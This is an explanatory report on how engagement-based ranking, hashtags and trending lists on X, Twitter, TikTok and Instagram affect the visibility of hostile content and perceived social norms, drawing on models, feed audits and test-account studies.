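The day after the study came out, Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, replied that its finding was "no longer true". According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier agreed about the cause, saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait. He said X had boosted friends' posts in July because it knew that angry replies were making people see more ragebait. Bier called the change a "15x boost" to the predictor and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

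The published code does contain the boost, but it raises the weight of a reply by 15 points, to four times its usual value, so Bier may have been describing it loosely.

Engadget gives no data for the claimed tenfold drop in ragebait, and its reporter's own feed suggested no such improvement. The change could plausibly have helped, because it lowers the relative rank of politicians and pundits, who follow back few of their many followers and are the accounts people tend to fight with. But it works by promoting friends, and the reply weight for everyone else stayed the same. Testing Bier's claim would require collecting feeds again, as was done in 2024.

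### How the keenest users can decide a ranking

Devoted fans can make hostile posts rise even without angry replies from opponents. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model that includes no such replies.

In the model, readers' opinions lie along a line and form a bell curve around the truth. News items are spread along the same line. Readers arrive one at a time, see the items in order of popularity and click on one. They may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. The model makes three assumptions about them:

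- Most readers prefer to click on items from their own side of the line.
- They are more likely to click on an item if it ranks higher.
- They highlight only items close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions are more willing to highlight anything at all.

The last assumption does most of the work. In its simplest form, the chance that a reader is willing to highlight is

chance = 1 − e^(−d²/2)

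where d is the distance of her opinion from the middle, in standard deviations. The chance is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Combined with the bell curve, this means that the most moderate 38% of readers supply only about 5% of the willing highlighters. The 32% who are more than one standard deviation from the middle supply about 70%.

The platform ranks items by a popularity score:

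popularity = clicks + η × highlights

The platform scores an item by adding its clicks to its highlights multiplied by η (eta), the weight it gives to a highlight. In an invented example, 900 readers click on a moderate item and 9 of them highlight it, while 100 readers click on an extreme item and 50 of them highlight it. If η is 0, the moderate item scores 900 and the extreme item scores 100. If η is 30, the moderate item scores 900 + 30 × 9 = 1,170 and the extreme item scores 100 + 30 × 50 = 1,600. The extreme item now ranks first, although nine in ten readers clicked on the moderate one. Later readers see the extreme item at the top and more of them click on it, which raises its score further.

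This can happen even if ranking only modestly affects what readers click. In the model, the top item is less than twice as likely to get a click as an equally appealing item at the bottom. Position matters more in real feeds, because most users never reach the bottom. When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on grew from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8.

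The result reverses if moderates are as willing to highlight as everyone else. More people are near the middle, so their highlights outnumber those from the extremes, and a higher η shifts attention towards the truth. Popularity rankings may therefore work well for restaurant reviews and badly for politics. A study of over 10 million American Facebook users found that people at the ideological extremes did much of the sharing of political news, but not of sport or entertainment.

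The effect on social norms therefore depends on who reacts to posts. If a prejudiced minority eagerly likes and shares its favourite posts while the tolerant majority reads without reacting, the ranking will make the minority look bigger than it is. The same ranking would favour the majority if its members reacted as readily. However, the model fits prejudice only loosely, because it has equally large extremes on both sides, and contempt for a minority group may have no opposite extreme of similar size.

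Germano and colleagues tested the model's prediction on Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", which they treat as a rise in η. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and on Facebook in particular, for political information became more likely to report extreme views than people who didn't, and their dislike of the other side grew too. These results fit the model, but Italy also held a general election in March 2018, within weeks of the change, and a bitter campaign could have affected heavy internet users differently from everyone else.

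### What hostility earns a platform, and what holds it back

A platform may lose business by removing hostile posts. Germano and colleagues cite field evidence from Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) that curbing toxic content reduced user engagement. In a 2024 paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argued that a platform funded by advertising may even profit from promoting harmful content if that content keeps people engaged. People with fewer insults to answer have less to do on the site and may prefer it that way, so the drop in engagement doesn't show that users missed the toxic posts.

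These incentives also change what people post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reports that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. The number of hostile posts can therefore grow even if the ranking formula stays the same.

Predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower a post's score. The studies of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts and the Germano model all leave them out, so they probably overstate how well a hostile post would do on X. How much they overstate it depends on how X weights objections relative to replies. Under X's August 2026 weights, and ignoring all other reactions, a stranger's post gets a net score of zero if a reader is about 9 times as likely to reply to it as to choose "not interested". The ratio is about 6 for blocks, 12 for mutes and 47 for reports.

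According to Mick, X later raised the penalty for "not interested", the most common of these objections, by a total of 29% in four steps between August and the start of December. If the reply weight hasn't changed, a stranger's post now needs about 11 likely replies for every likely "not interested".

The "not interested" button measures boredom as much as offence. Mick describes the prediction as X's estimate of how likely someone is not to care about a post, which tends to rise as the post spreads beyond people interested in its topic. A gripping insult may therefore score better on that measure than a dull but kind post. The penalty is also much weaker between mutual followers, because the boost they receive means that fewer than three likely replies cancel out one likely "not interested".

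## Hashtags and trending lists

A ranked feed selects posts for one reader, who cannot easily tell how many other people write similar posts. Hashtags and trending lists come closer to showing that number, but they can mislead, because people also use a hashtag to object to it and trending lists rank topics by sudden growth rather than size.

### What a hashtag does

A hashtag is a word or phrase with a # in front, such as #MeToo. Fortune (2023) credits the idea to Chris Messina, one of Twitter's first users, who suggested it as a way to group posts by theme. A hashtag makes a post easier to find through search and helps ranking software identify its subject. It also connects strangers who post about the same topic. Users who tap a hashtag in X's trending list get search results that include posts by people they don't follow.

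Hashtags matter for norms mainly because they show each participant that others are taking part. When a woman adds #MeToo to a post about harassment at work, her post appears alongside others with the same tag, and another woman deciding whether to speak can see that others already have. That is evidence of a descriptive norm. A hashtag that expresses a position also seems to show what its users approve of, so it can influence beliefs about injunctive norms too.

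Hashtag counts leave out people who see a hashtag and decide not to use it, so 50,000 uses might represent most of a community or a tiny part of it. Counting posts can also give a different picture from counting users. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (Gallagher, Reagan and colleagues, 2018) examined a 10% sample of tweets from August 2014 to August 2015 and found 767,139 with #BlackLivesMatter and 101,498 with the rival slogan #AllLivesMatter. #BlackLivesMatter had 7.6 times as many tweets, but only 4.7 times as many users.

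X shows the approximate number of posts below some trends and, below others, who in the user's network is posting about them. A few familiar names may persuade users more than a high post count.

### How a trending list detects a burst

In 2010, some users suspected Twitter of blocking #wikileaks from its list of trends. Twitter denied it and explained that a topic trends when people suddenly start to discuss it much more than usual. People were tweeting about WikiLeaks a lot, but the volume wasn't rising fast enough compared with an average day.

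One simple way to detect such a burst is a z-score:

z = (current uses − expected uses) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of uses normally varies. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017) describes a version by Naaman and colleagues, who compared each word's frequency on Twitter with its average for the same hour in other weeks. They counted the 30 words with the highest scores as trending. Here is the calculation for two invented hashtags:

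| | Small hashtag | Large hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| Current uses | 400 | 10,400 |
| Expected uses | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 50 | 400 |
| Extra uses | 300 | 400 |
| **z-score** | **6** | **1** |

The small hashtag scores much higher, although people used the large one 26 times as often and its use rose by more. The large hashtag would need 12,400 uses to match that score.

If a hashtag mocking a minority were used 400 times at the same hour every week, its expected value would be 400 and its score would be zero. Hashtags used at a steady rate therefore don't trend, whether they express contempt or support. Readers who treat the list as a ranking of popular opinions will overestimate the popularity of views whose hashtags have just surged.

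Very rare words are also a problem, because a few uses can give them a high score. If a hashtag normally gets 2 uses with a standard deviation of 1, ten uses are enough for a score of 8. *Whoo.ly* (2014), which describes a tool for finding neighbourhood news on Twitter, deals with this by requiring at least 20 mentions in two hours. *Cross Event Detection and Topic Evolution Mining in cross events* (2026) also compares counts with an expected value and a standard deviation, but gives more weight to phrases that many different people use. A phrase from a single account gets no weight, however often that account repeats it.

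X's *Trends Recommendations* describes a similar process without giving the formula. The software discards posts from accounts classed as untrustworthy, such as new ones with few followers, and removes swear words. It then counts the remaining phrases over several lengths of time and scores them. The swear-word filter may stop a crude insult from trending, but a hostile slogan in ordinary words could get through. If a hashtag breaks X's rules, X can also keep it off the list, although users can still search for it.

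X then usually tailors the list to the user. It adds each trend's score to 1.5 times a measure of how well the trend matches the user's interests. If both run from 0 to 1, a trend that scores 0.9 but matches at only 0.2 gets 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.2. One that scores 0.5 and matches at 0.8 gets 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.7, so it ranks higher. Machine-learned models then reorder the trends to increase engagement. Someone who often reads about immigration might therefore see a hostile hashtag about migrants and assume that the whole country is discussing it. In the European Union, X doesn't personalise the trends it shows beside the main feed.

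Organised groups sometimes coordinate their posts to get a slogan onto the trending list, where it can pass for a spontaneous outcry. If they succeed, real users join in, and those who respond angrily also add to the count. The publicity may be brief. In Twitter's early years, most trends lasted only 20 to 40 minutes, and longer ones came mainly from traditional news media.

### A hostile hashtag in the pandemic

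The spread of #chinesevirus in March 2020 shows how quickly a hostile crowd can become visible. In *After “The China Virus” Went Viral*, Darling-Hammond, Michaels and colleagues report that retweets containing "Chinese virus" and related terms rose by 650% on 8 March. The next day, use of these terms in conservative news articles rose by 800%. After President Trump first tweeted "Chinese virus" on 16 March, the average number of people using #chinesevirus each day rose from 94 to about 7,900 in a sample of English-language tweets.

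Two coders examined the other hashtags in these tweets and judged half of those accompanying #chinesevirus to be anti-Asian, compared with a fifth of those accompanying #covid19. The anti-Asian share alongside #chinesevirus fell from 56% to 50% after Trump's tweet, so the newcomers were no more hostile than the earlier users. But there were far more of them, and the number of anti-Asian hashtags alongside #chinesevirus in the sample rose from about 2,200 in the week before the tweet to 390,000 in the week after.

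These counts can't show whether the hashtag made anyone more prejudiced or gave already prejudiced people a shared label. They also don't separate the effect of Twitter's software from the effect of a president and the press repeating the phrase.

The review *Anti-Asian sentiment on social media and mental health* summarises an analysis of 13 million tweets posted between January 2020 and April 2021, which found that the use of anti-Asian terms peaked early and then declined, while messages opposing anti-Asian hate increased, especially after violent attacks. Hashtags also helped the targets of the abuse organise. *Types of Racism and Twitter Users’ Responses Amid the COVID-19 Outbreak* describes how Asian groups in France started #JeNeSuisPasUnVirus ("I am not a virus"), which users soon translated into English, Spanish and Chinese.

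### Hashtags on behalf of marginalised people

Before #MeToo spread in October 2017, many victims of sexual violence had good reason to think that speaking out would be unusual and unwelcome. The hashtag let anyone see how many others were speaking out, and sympathetic replies could suggest that doing so was welcome.

The clearest evidence that #MeToo changed behaviour comes from police records. *The Effects of Social Movements* (Levy and Mattsson, 2020) compares reports of sexual and other crimes in 30 OECD countries before and after the movement began. This comparison helps rule out a general change in how readily people contact the police. The paper estimates that #MeToo increased reports of sexual crimes by 10% in its first six months, and that the effect lasted at least 15 months. Gauthier, an economist at Bocconi University, also found more reporting, along with a higher chance of arrest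 for offenders and signs that the movement deterred some crimes. If fewer crimes took place, victims' willingness to report may have risen by more than 10%.

Both studies measure the whole movement, which included newspaper investigations and famous accusers. They don't show how much of the change would have happened without a hashtag, let alone without ranked feeds.

#BlackLivesMatter spread much more slowly at first. As *#JusticeforGeorgeFloyd* recounts, the organiser Alicia Garza ended a Facebook post with the phrase in 2013, after a jury acquitted the man who had killed the Black teenager Trayvon Martin. Garza's friend Patrisse Cullors turned it into a hashtag. It went viral only in 2014, after a white police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri.

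*Black Lives Matter protests shift public discourse* (Dunivin, Yan and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than three dozen related terms in Google searches, tweets, national news and visits to Wikipedia. During protests, people searched for these terms up to 100 times as often as in the preceding weeks, according to the University of Washington (2022). Some of the interest lasted after the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. From August to December 2020, daily visits to Wikipedia's page on systemic racism were 5.5 times as high as a year earlier, and visits to its page on prison abolition were 1.6 times as high. In the movement's early years, people mostly searched for police shootings and victims' names, but by 2020 they were also looking up "redlining", the practice of denying loans to people in Black neighbourhoods.

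This is good evidence that more people encountered antiracist ideas, but searching for a term doesn't imply agreement. *Attention and counter-framing in the Black Lives Matter movement on Twitter* found that right-wing accounts also engaged more with the movement's issues after Floyd's murder. Since the surges coincided with street protests, the hashtag's spread may have reflected a change in public debate as much as it caused one.

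### When opponents capture a hashtag

Anyone can use a hashtag, including opponents who want to mock or argue with its supporters. Researchers call this hijacking. Gallagher and colleagues studied it in tweets from eight weeks when both #BlackLivesMatter and #AllLivesMatter peaked. They looked for words that distinguished the two sets of tweets, and checked whether each word came from many different tweets or from a few popular retweets.

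After a grand jury declined to indict the officer who killed Michael Brown, words such as "structural" and "oppression" stood out in #AllLivesMatter tweets. They came from a few popular retweets by Black Lives Matter supporters, who complained that #AllLivesMatter users ignored these subjects. Conservatives hijacked #BlackLivesMatter too, but their posts made up a much smaller part of its conversation.

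Tweets containing both hashtags made up 23% of the #AllLivesMatter tweets in the full sample and 3% of the #BlackLivesMatter tweets. #BlackLivesMatter was the most central topic in the #AllLivesMatter conversation in six of the eight weeks, while #AllLivesMatter never ranked above fifth in the #BlackLivesMatter conversation. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that Black Lives Matter activists kept the argument largely inside #AllLivesMatter, which left their own hashtag free for a wider range of subjects. However, they studied only weeks of intense activity, and a movement may find its hashtag harder to defend when fewer supporters are paying attention.

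Hijacking a hashtag has mixed effects on perceived norms. A critic who posts under #AllLivesMatter raises its count and helps it trend. People who open the hashtag will find the objections, but those who see only the trending list may overestimate its support.

It also makes hostility harder to attribute. *What Truly Matters?* (Dacon and Tang, 2021) examined these hashtags from 2013 to 2020 and found excessive use of prejudicial hashtags in the counter-protests. Critics quoting or ridiculing the prejudice could have posted some of them.

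### Do hashtags still affect reach?

Software can now identify a post's subject from its text, images and sound, which makes hashtags less necessary. In December 2024, Musk asked X's users to stop adding them because "the system doesn't need them anymore" (NewsX). X banned hashtags from advertisements in June 2025, but not from ordinary posts (NDTV, 2025). In April 2026, it introduced topic feeds for which its AI model, Grok, analyses posts and sorts them into more than 75 categories (The Human2AI, *X launches Grok-powered custom topic feeds*, 2026). By June, X was also using Grok to analyse posts for its existing timeline (Roboin, *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, 2026).

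Instagram has been less consistent about hashtags. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said in February 2025 that they "don't work" for increasing reach and repeated this in May, Social Media Today reports. In December, Instagram began limiting posts to five hashtags. Mosseri again said that they help with search but "don't increase your reach", according to Peters, in *Instagram wants to limit hashtag spam*. Yet the company's announcement, quoted in the trade magazine Nursery Management, advised that a few well-chosen hashtags could improve a post's performance. Perhaps a precise hashtag helps the software find the right audience, while many generic ones have no effect. Business Today (2025) reports that Instagram now prioritises caption keywords, on-screen text and visual content, and that generic hashtags may even hurt.

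TikTok also allows five hashtags per post, but in an in-app warning it tells users to "use accurate hashtags to get more views", as MediaPost's *TikTok Limits Hashtags As Algorithms Become More Sophisticated* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes that X still recommends relevant hashtags in its official guidelines to help people discover posts. It also cites a review by the social media company Later, in which 20 hashtags worked best on Instagram, far more than Instagram recommends. Companies have their own reasons to discourage clutter, and people who use 20 hashtags may differ in other ways from those who use three. Settling the question would take an experiment that adds hashtags at random to otherwise similar posts.

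Even if hashtags no longer increase reach, people can still recognise one as a sign that the author chose to take part. A topic that software infers from a post gives no such sign. Inferred topics may also make it harder for supporters to keep a space of their own. Software that sorts posts by subject and ignores their stance could put attacks on a minority next to posts by its members, even if nobody hijacks a hashtag.

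Some shared lists are also disappearing. In July 2025 YouTube retired its Trending page, which had shown everyone in a country the same videos. 9to5Google's *YouTube removing the Trending page in favor of Charts, recommendations* reports YouTube's explanation that trends now come from many separate communities. Goncalves and Ng, in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022–2025)*, describe the page as a rare baseline for studying what the public was watching. Without such a list, viewers rely more on personalised recommendations to judge what is popular, and researchers have to collect individual users' feeds to see what is being recommended.

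## Audits that compare ranked and unranked feeds of real users

The most direct way to measure amplification is to compare the feed a platform's ranking system would show a person with a chronological feed for the same person at the same moment. Researchers usually collect the ranked feed with a browser extension that volunteers install and that copies posts from the page. A platform can make a similar comparison from its own records.

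If angry posts get more likes and shares than calm ones, the software may have pushed them, or people may have chosen to follow angry accounts. Comparing ranked and unranked feeds for the same user rules out the second explanation, because the same followed accounts supply both feeds. Any extra anger in the ranked feed has to come from what the software picked or added.

Comparing ranked and unranked feeds doesn't show why the software picked particular posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) make this criticism of all audits that look only at outputs, but their own audit of the code X published in 2025 was also limited. They found 13 places where the working code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

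### Anger and hostility in 806 people's feeds

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter from 11 to 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. An extension copied the top of each person's ranked feed while an overlay hid the tweets. At the same time, the researchers requested the newest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

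The researchers took the first ten tweets from each feed. On average, only 2.35 of the ten appeared in both. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they thought a tweet was political and leaned left or right, they also said whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards someone on the other side. Participants could repeat the exercise up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

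The supplement to Milli and colleagues' paper gives the averages:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Author's sadness | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Author's anxiety | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Author's happiness | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
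| Reader wants such tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The emotion scores use a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The scores for whether users wanted a tweet run from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation across users' chronological feeds. Twitter's ranking raised the anger in an average feed by almost half the typical gap between one user's chronological feed and the average chronological feed.

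Twitter's ranking amplifies hostile tweets by about 36%, which adds roughly one hostile tweet for every 32 tweets in the feed. Part of this increase may come from the ranking choosing more political tweets, since the researchers counted every non-political tweet as free of political hostility. The choice of more political tweets can't fully explain the increase in anger, because the ranking raised anger even more among political tweets alone, by 0.75 standard deviations.

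Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets (by 0.27 standard deviations) and somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17), but also slightly happier (by 0.12). They gave these answers one tweet at a time, so the figures measure momentary reactions and may be weak evidence of lasting dislike.

Users said they liked the ranked feed very slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by these answers, it contained less hostility.

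Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They tested 26 outcomes, and without a registered plan they could have reported only the striking ones. They disclosed some departures from the plan. They stopped at about 1,700 pairs of feeds instead of 2,000 because they ran out of money. They also accidentally offered a five-point hostility scale for some tweets and a yes-or-no question for others, so they counted anything above "not at all" as hostile. The 11.6% therefore includes tweets that readers found only slightly hostile. Labels from the language model GPT-4 showed the same overall pattern as the readers' judgements.

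The sample was young, and 77% of it leaned left, but the increase in hostile tweets also held for right-leaning users alone.

A bigger limitation now is that the audit took place five months before Twitter became X, and X has since replaced the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer report that by 2025 the published code still contained parts from 2023 that the live system no longer used, and that X was using its language model Grok in moderation, labelling and ranking. X published a newer, transformer-based system in January 2026. The 36% figure is good evidence of what ranking by predicted engagement did on one platform in early 2023, but it can't be assumed to hold for X today.

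### Whose posts gained visibility

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same feeds to find which accounts the ranking helped. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones, then counted how many of the 376 would see each account in each feed.

Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants (a quarter) and the ranked feeds of 179 (almost half). Several right-wing commentators each gained 25 or more viewers, while the satirical site The Onion lost 43, the Associated Press 40 and the New York Times 33. This concentration on a few accounts matters for norms because people who judge public opinion from the same provocative accounts will tend to make the same mistake, and comparing impressions with a friend won't correct it.

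To explain these gains and losses, Efstratiou and colleagues ran a regression on 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. They used Google's language model Gemini to judge whether each tweet was "stirring up conflict". Other things being equal, accounts did better in the ranked feed if:

- more of their tweets stirred up conflict
- Musk had replied to or retweeted them since buying Twitter, which went with about 1.5 more viewers out of 376

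Accounts did worse if they posted more links or political content, or had an official business or government badge. Paying for Twitter's blue tick made no detectable difference.

On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets stirred conflict, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had interacted with 99 of the 588 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if his attention had been spread evenly. Once the regression allowed for all this, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. But left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones, so conflict and Musk's attention don't account for the whole political gap.

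Efstratiou and colleagues say that their findings are not necessarily causal. For instance, Musk may have replied to certain accounts because the ranking had already shown them to him. The conflict label is also rough. Gemini scored 0.7 when checked against 200 tweets that one of the researchers labelled by hand, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The label also covers any kind of conflict, including tweets that attack no social group, such as the researchers' example of an agitating tweet, which accuses a politician of trying to destroy America.

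The advantage for the political right predates Musk. When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. This group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared it with a random sample of users who had the ranked feed. They compared different people rather than two feeds for the same person, but random assignment makes groups this large alike on average.

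"Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter" examined tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

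Parties on the far left and far right, such as Germany's AfD and Spain's Vox, generally gained less from Twitter's ranking than moderate parties in the same country. This counts against the idea that the ranking simply favoured extremes. But elected politicians write only a tiny part of what people read, and an anonymous account may well post things that a member of parliament would not.

Huszár and colleagues think their figures understate the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had shared. They suggest using a similar method to study hate speech and abuse, but did not measure either.

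### What X's ranked feed contained in summer 2023

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected much longer feeds during an experiment that also shifted some participants' political opinions. Their browser extension copied the first 100 posts from each person's ranked and chronological feeds. In July 2023, 784 people ran it, and 599 did so at the end of the study in August and September. The researchers then used the language model Llama 3 to sort the posts by political leaning and account type.

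| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Estimated change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| By conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.8 |
| By liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +3.1 |
| By news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The estimates in the last column adjust for differences between users, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the other two.

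The table supports the paper's main finding that X promoted conservative content, but the largest change by far is the loss of news. X also promoted activists on both sides. Conservative activists' share grew by about a third and liberal activists' by about a quarter, though liberal activists gained slightly more posts. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%.

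The difference in popularity may matter more for norms. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked one. Because likes suggest approval, a hostile post in the ranked feed will often seem to have wide support, even if a chronological feed would have shown the same opinion in a post with three likes.

These feeds also predate the current ranking system, as do the feeds that Epstein and colleagues collected in autumn 2024 to study which values X boosted.

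### Insults, threats and the people they target

In a French audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) counted insults, threats and obscenities, which are closer to marginalising content than any of these categories. They recruited volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements, and recorded what the volunteers' desktop browsers displayed.

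They compared each person's timeline with all the tweets, excluding retweets, from the accounts that person followed, rather than with the top of a chronological feed. The automatic classifier Detoxify marked about 2.2% of the followed accounts' tweets as toxic. If Twitter had chosen among them at random, about 2.2% of the tweets it showed from those accounts would also have been toxic. Between 14 January and 7 February 2023, the share was 48.7% higher, or about 3.3%. In an earlier month, with 101 participants, it was 32% higher than the baseline. Both figures are close to the 39.2% that Morosini and colleagues later measured on X with AI agents, although the methods differ too much for a strict comparison.

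Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that toxic tweets rose because they attracted more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets. But tweets with the highest reply rates almost disappeared from people's timelines, with an amplification of −97%, which seems to contradict this explanation. The researchers suggest that Twitter stopped recommending popular tweets after a while to make room for newer ones. The measure could also be partly responsible, because a reply rate divides replies by views, so a tweet that Twitter showed to hardly anyone can have a high rate with only a few replies.

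The 48.7% covers only tweets from followed accounts. About 37% of the tweets in participants' timelines came from accounts they didn't follow, and these had no natural baseline. Bouchaud and colleagues found that the share of far-right tweets was larger among these than among tweets from followed accounts, by a factor of 4.2 for far-left participants and 1.9 for those near the centre. Far-right accounts may be more likely to demean minorities, but the researchers didn't check what these tweets said about anyone.

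It also didn't break down toxic tweets by target. Besides missing politely worded contempt, a classifier can flag posts by the people it is meant to protect. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) examines this problem in a model that Twitter used to keep borderline abusive English tweets out of the feeds of people who didn't follow the author. If such a model mistakes a gay user's joking use of a slur for abuse, fewer strangers will see the joke. An auditor who uses a similar model may then record the joke's reduced reach as a fall in abuse.

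The Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues contrast with their own, did look at race and religion. If ranking by engagement shows a white user relatively fewer posts by Black users, it could affect norms even without insults, because she is less likely to notice that Black users object to something her friends find normal. But the study measured whose posts people saw, and a post by a member of one's own group can be for or against another group.

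### What the extensions miss

Audits of the home feed miss much of what people read on a platform. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used an extension to show Twitter users the ranked feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order. Participants saw more than a thousand tweets on average during the observation week, and over half came from outside the home timeline, which would include search results, profile pages and replies. People object to posts in the replies, so an audit that records a demeaning joke but not the many replies objecting to it misses most of the evidence about what others approve of.

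The volunteers are also unusual. An extension that runs in a desktop browser can't record feeds in a phone app, and many people won't install one. Of the 6,043 people who completed Gauthier and colleagues' first survey, only 13% ran the extension, even though doing so paid extra. Twitter's experiment avoided both problems because the company could log what appeared on any user's device. The company counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. Outside researchers usually know only what was near the top of a feed.

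Averages can also hide the influence of individual posts. Milli and colleagues point out that a few memorable tweets may influence people more than all the others they scroll past. One vicious post about a reader's religion could shape her idea of what is acceptable on the platform but would barely change the average for her feed.

Since Milli and colleagues have shared their data, other researchers could relabel the tweets for contempt towards particular groups, as Efstratiou and colleagues did for conflict. They would struggle to find enough contemptuous tweets, however. If one tweet in ten thousand demeaned Roma people, the roughly 17,300 tweets from the tops of the chronological feeds would contain about two. Even if ranking doubled that number to four, researchers could not distinguish the increase from chance.

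## Audits that use test accounts

Demeaning posts are scarce in volunteers' feeds, so researchers can instead run test accounts, also called sock puppets, with interests likely to bring such posts up. Much of the recent evidence on misogynistic and antisemitic recommendations comes from these audits. They show that a new account's feed can fill with such content within hours, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens to real people.

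### Setting up and comparing the accounts

A full audit with test accounts has five steps:

1. Researchers create accounts with set traits, such as an age, a sex and a location. The accounts are new, so no earlier activity can affect the results.
2. They decide what each account will search for, watch, like or follow. A person or a program then carries out this script.
3. They record what the platform recommends.
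4. People or software label the recommended posts, for example as misogynistic or not.
5. They compare the results with those of control accounts, which differ from the others in only one respect.

Researchers could, for instance, test whether Instagram shows boys and girls different videos by registering 20 accounts as male and 20 as female and making all 40 behave identically. If the male accounts got 12 misogynistic videos per hundred and the female accounts got 4, the registered sex would be the likely reason. To test whether likes matter, they would need more accounts that watch the same videos but like nothing.

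Comparing test accounts with one another can't reveal misogyny that the platform promotes equally to everyone. A chronological feed often can't serve as a baseline either, because it is empty for an account that follows nobody.

### Misogynistic videos on TikTok and Instagram

Two university studies from 2024 used test accounts to look for misogyny. At University College London, Kaitlyn Regehr and colleagues ran TikTok accounts modelled on different types of teenage boys for a week. *Safer Scrolling* reported that misogynistic videos rose from 13% to 56% of recommendations in five days. At Dublin City University, Catherine Baker, Debbie Ging and Maja Brandt Andreasen ran five TikTok accounts and five YouTube Shorts accounts on blank phones for *Recommending Toxicity*. Every male account received anti-feminist or other extremist videos within 23 minutes, including accounts that had not looked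 for any. After two to three hours of viewing, over three-quarters of the recommendations on both platforms were toxic.

A Danish study from October 2026 found such videos even sooner. B.T.'s *Unge mænd møder kvindefjendsk indhold efter få minutters scrolling* (2026) reports that government ministers commissioned the study from the Center for Digital Pædagogik and the analysis firm Analyse & Tal. The researchers created eight TikTok profiles of fictional young men aged 16 to 19, with interests in fitness, dating, investing and gaming. Each profile searched for and interacted with videos about its interests, then scrolled automatically for an hour. The researchers looked for content from the "manosphere", online communities that demean women or promote limits on their freedom. The first such video appeared after three minutes on average, and after 21 seconds in the fastest case.

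The 21-second result adds no information beyond the average. If these videos appear at random, once every 180 seconds on average, the fastest of eight accounts should see one after about 180 ÷ 8 = 22.5 seconds.

The researchers also analysed a year of TikTok viewing history from each of 29 young men aged 15 to 22 and found that they saw an average of five to six manosphere videos a week. A test account shown one every three minutes would reach that number in 15 to 18 minutes. This comparison is rough because the test measured only the wait for the first video. The researchers also call the weekly figure a minimum, since they could not identify every relevant video. The 29 men are not a representative sample. Still, the gap suggests that an hour with a narrowly scripted account is a poor guide to what a young man sees in an ordinary week.

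In November 2026, the charity ActionAid published *Suggerito per te* (2026) ("Suggested for you"), an Italian study of Instagram. Silvia Semenzin, a digital sociologist who worked on the study, explained the test in *A un ragazzo bastano 9 minuti per trovare il primo video sessista* (De Juliis, 2026). The study used four profiles, two of which only scrolled. The other two, one male and one female, searched for a topic, watched the first three videos in full, liked them and went back to Instagram's suggestions. Whenever a sexist video appeared, they watched it to the end and liked it too.

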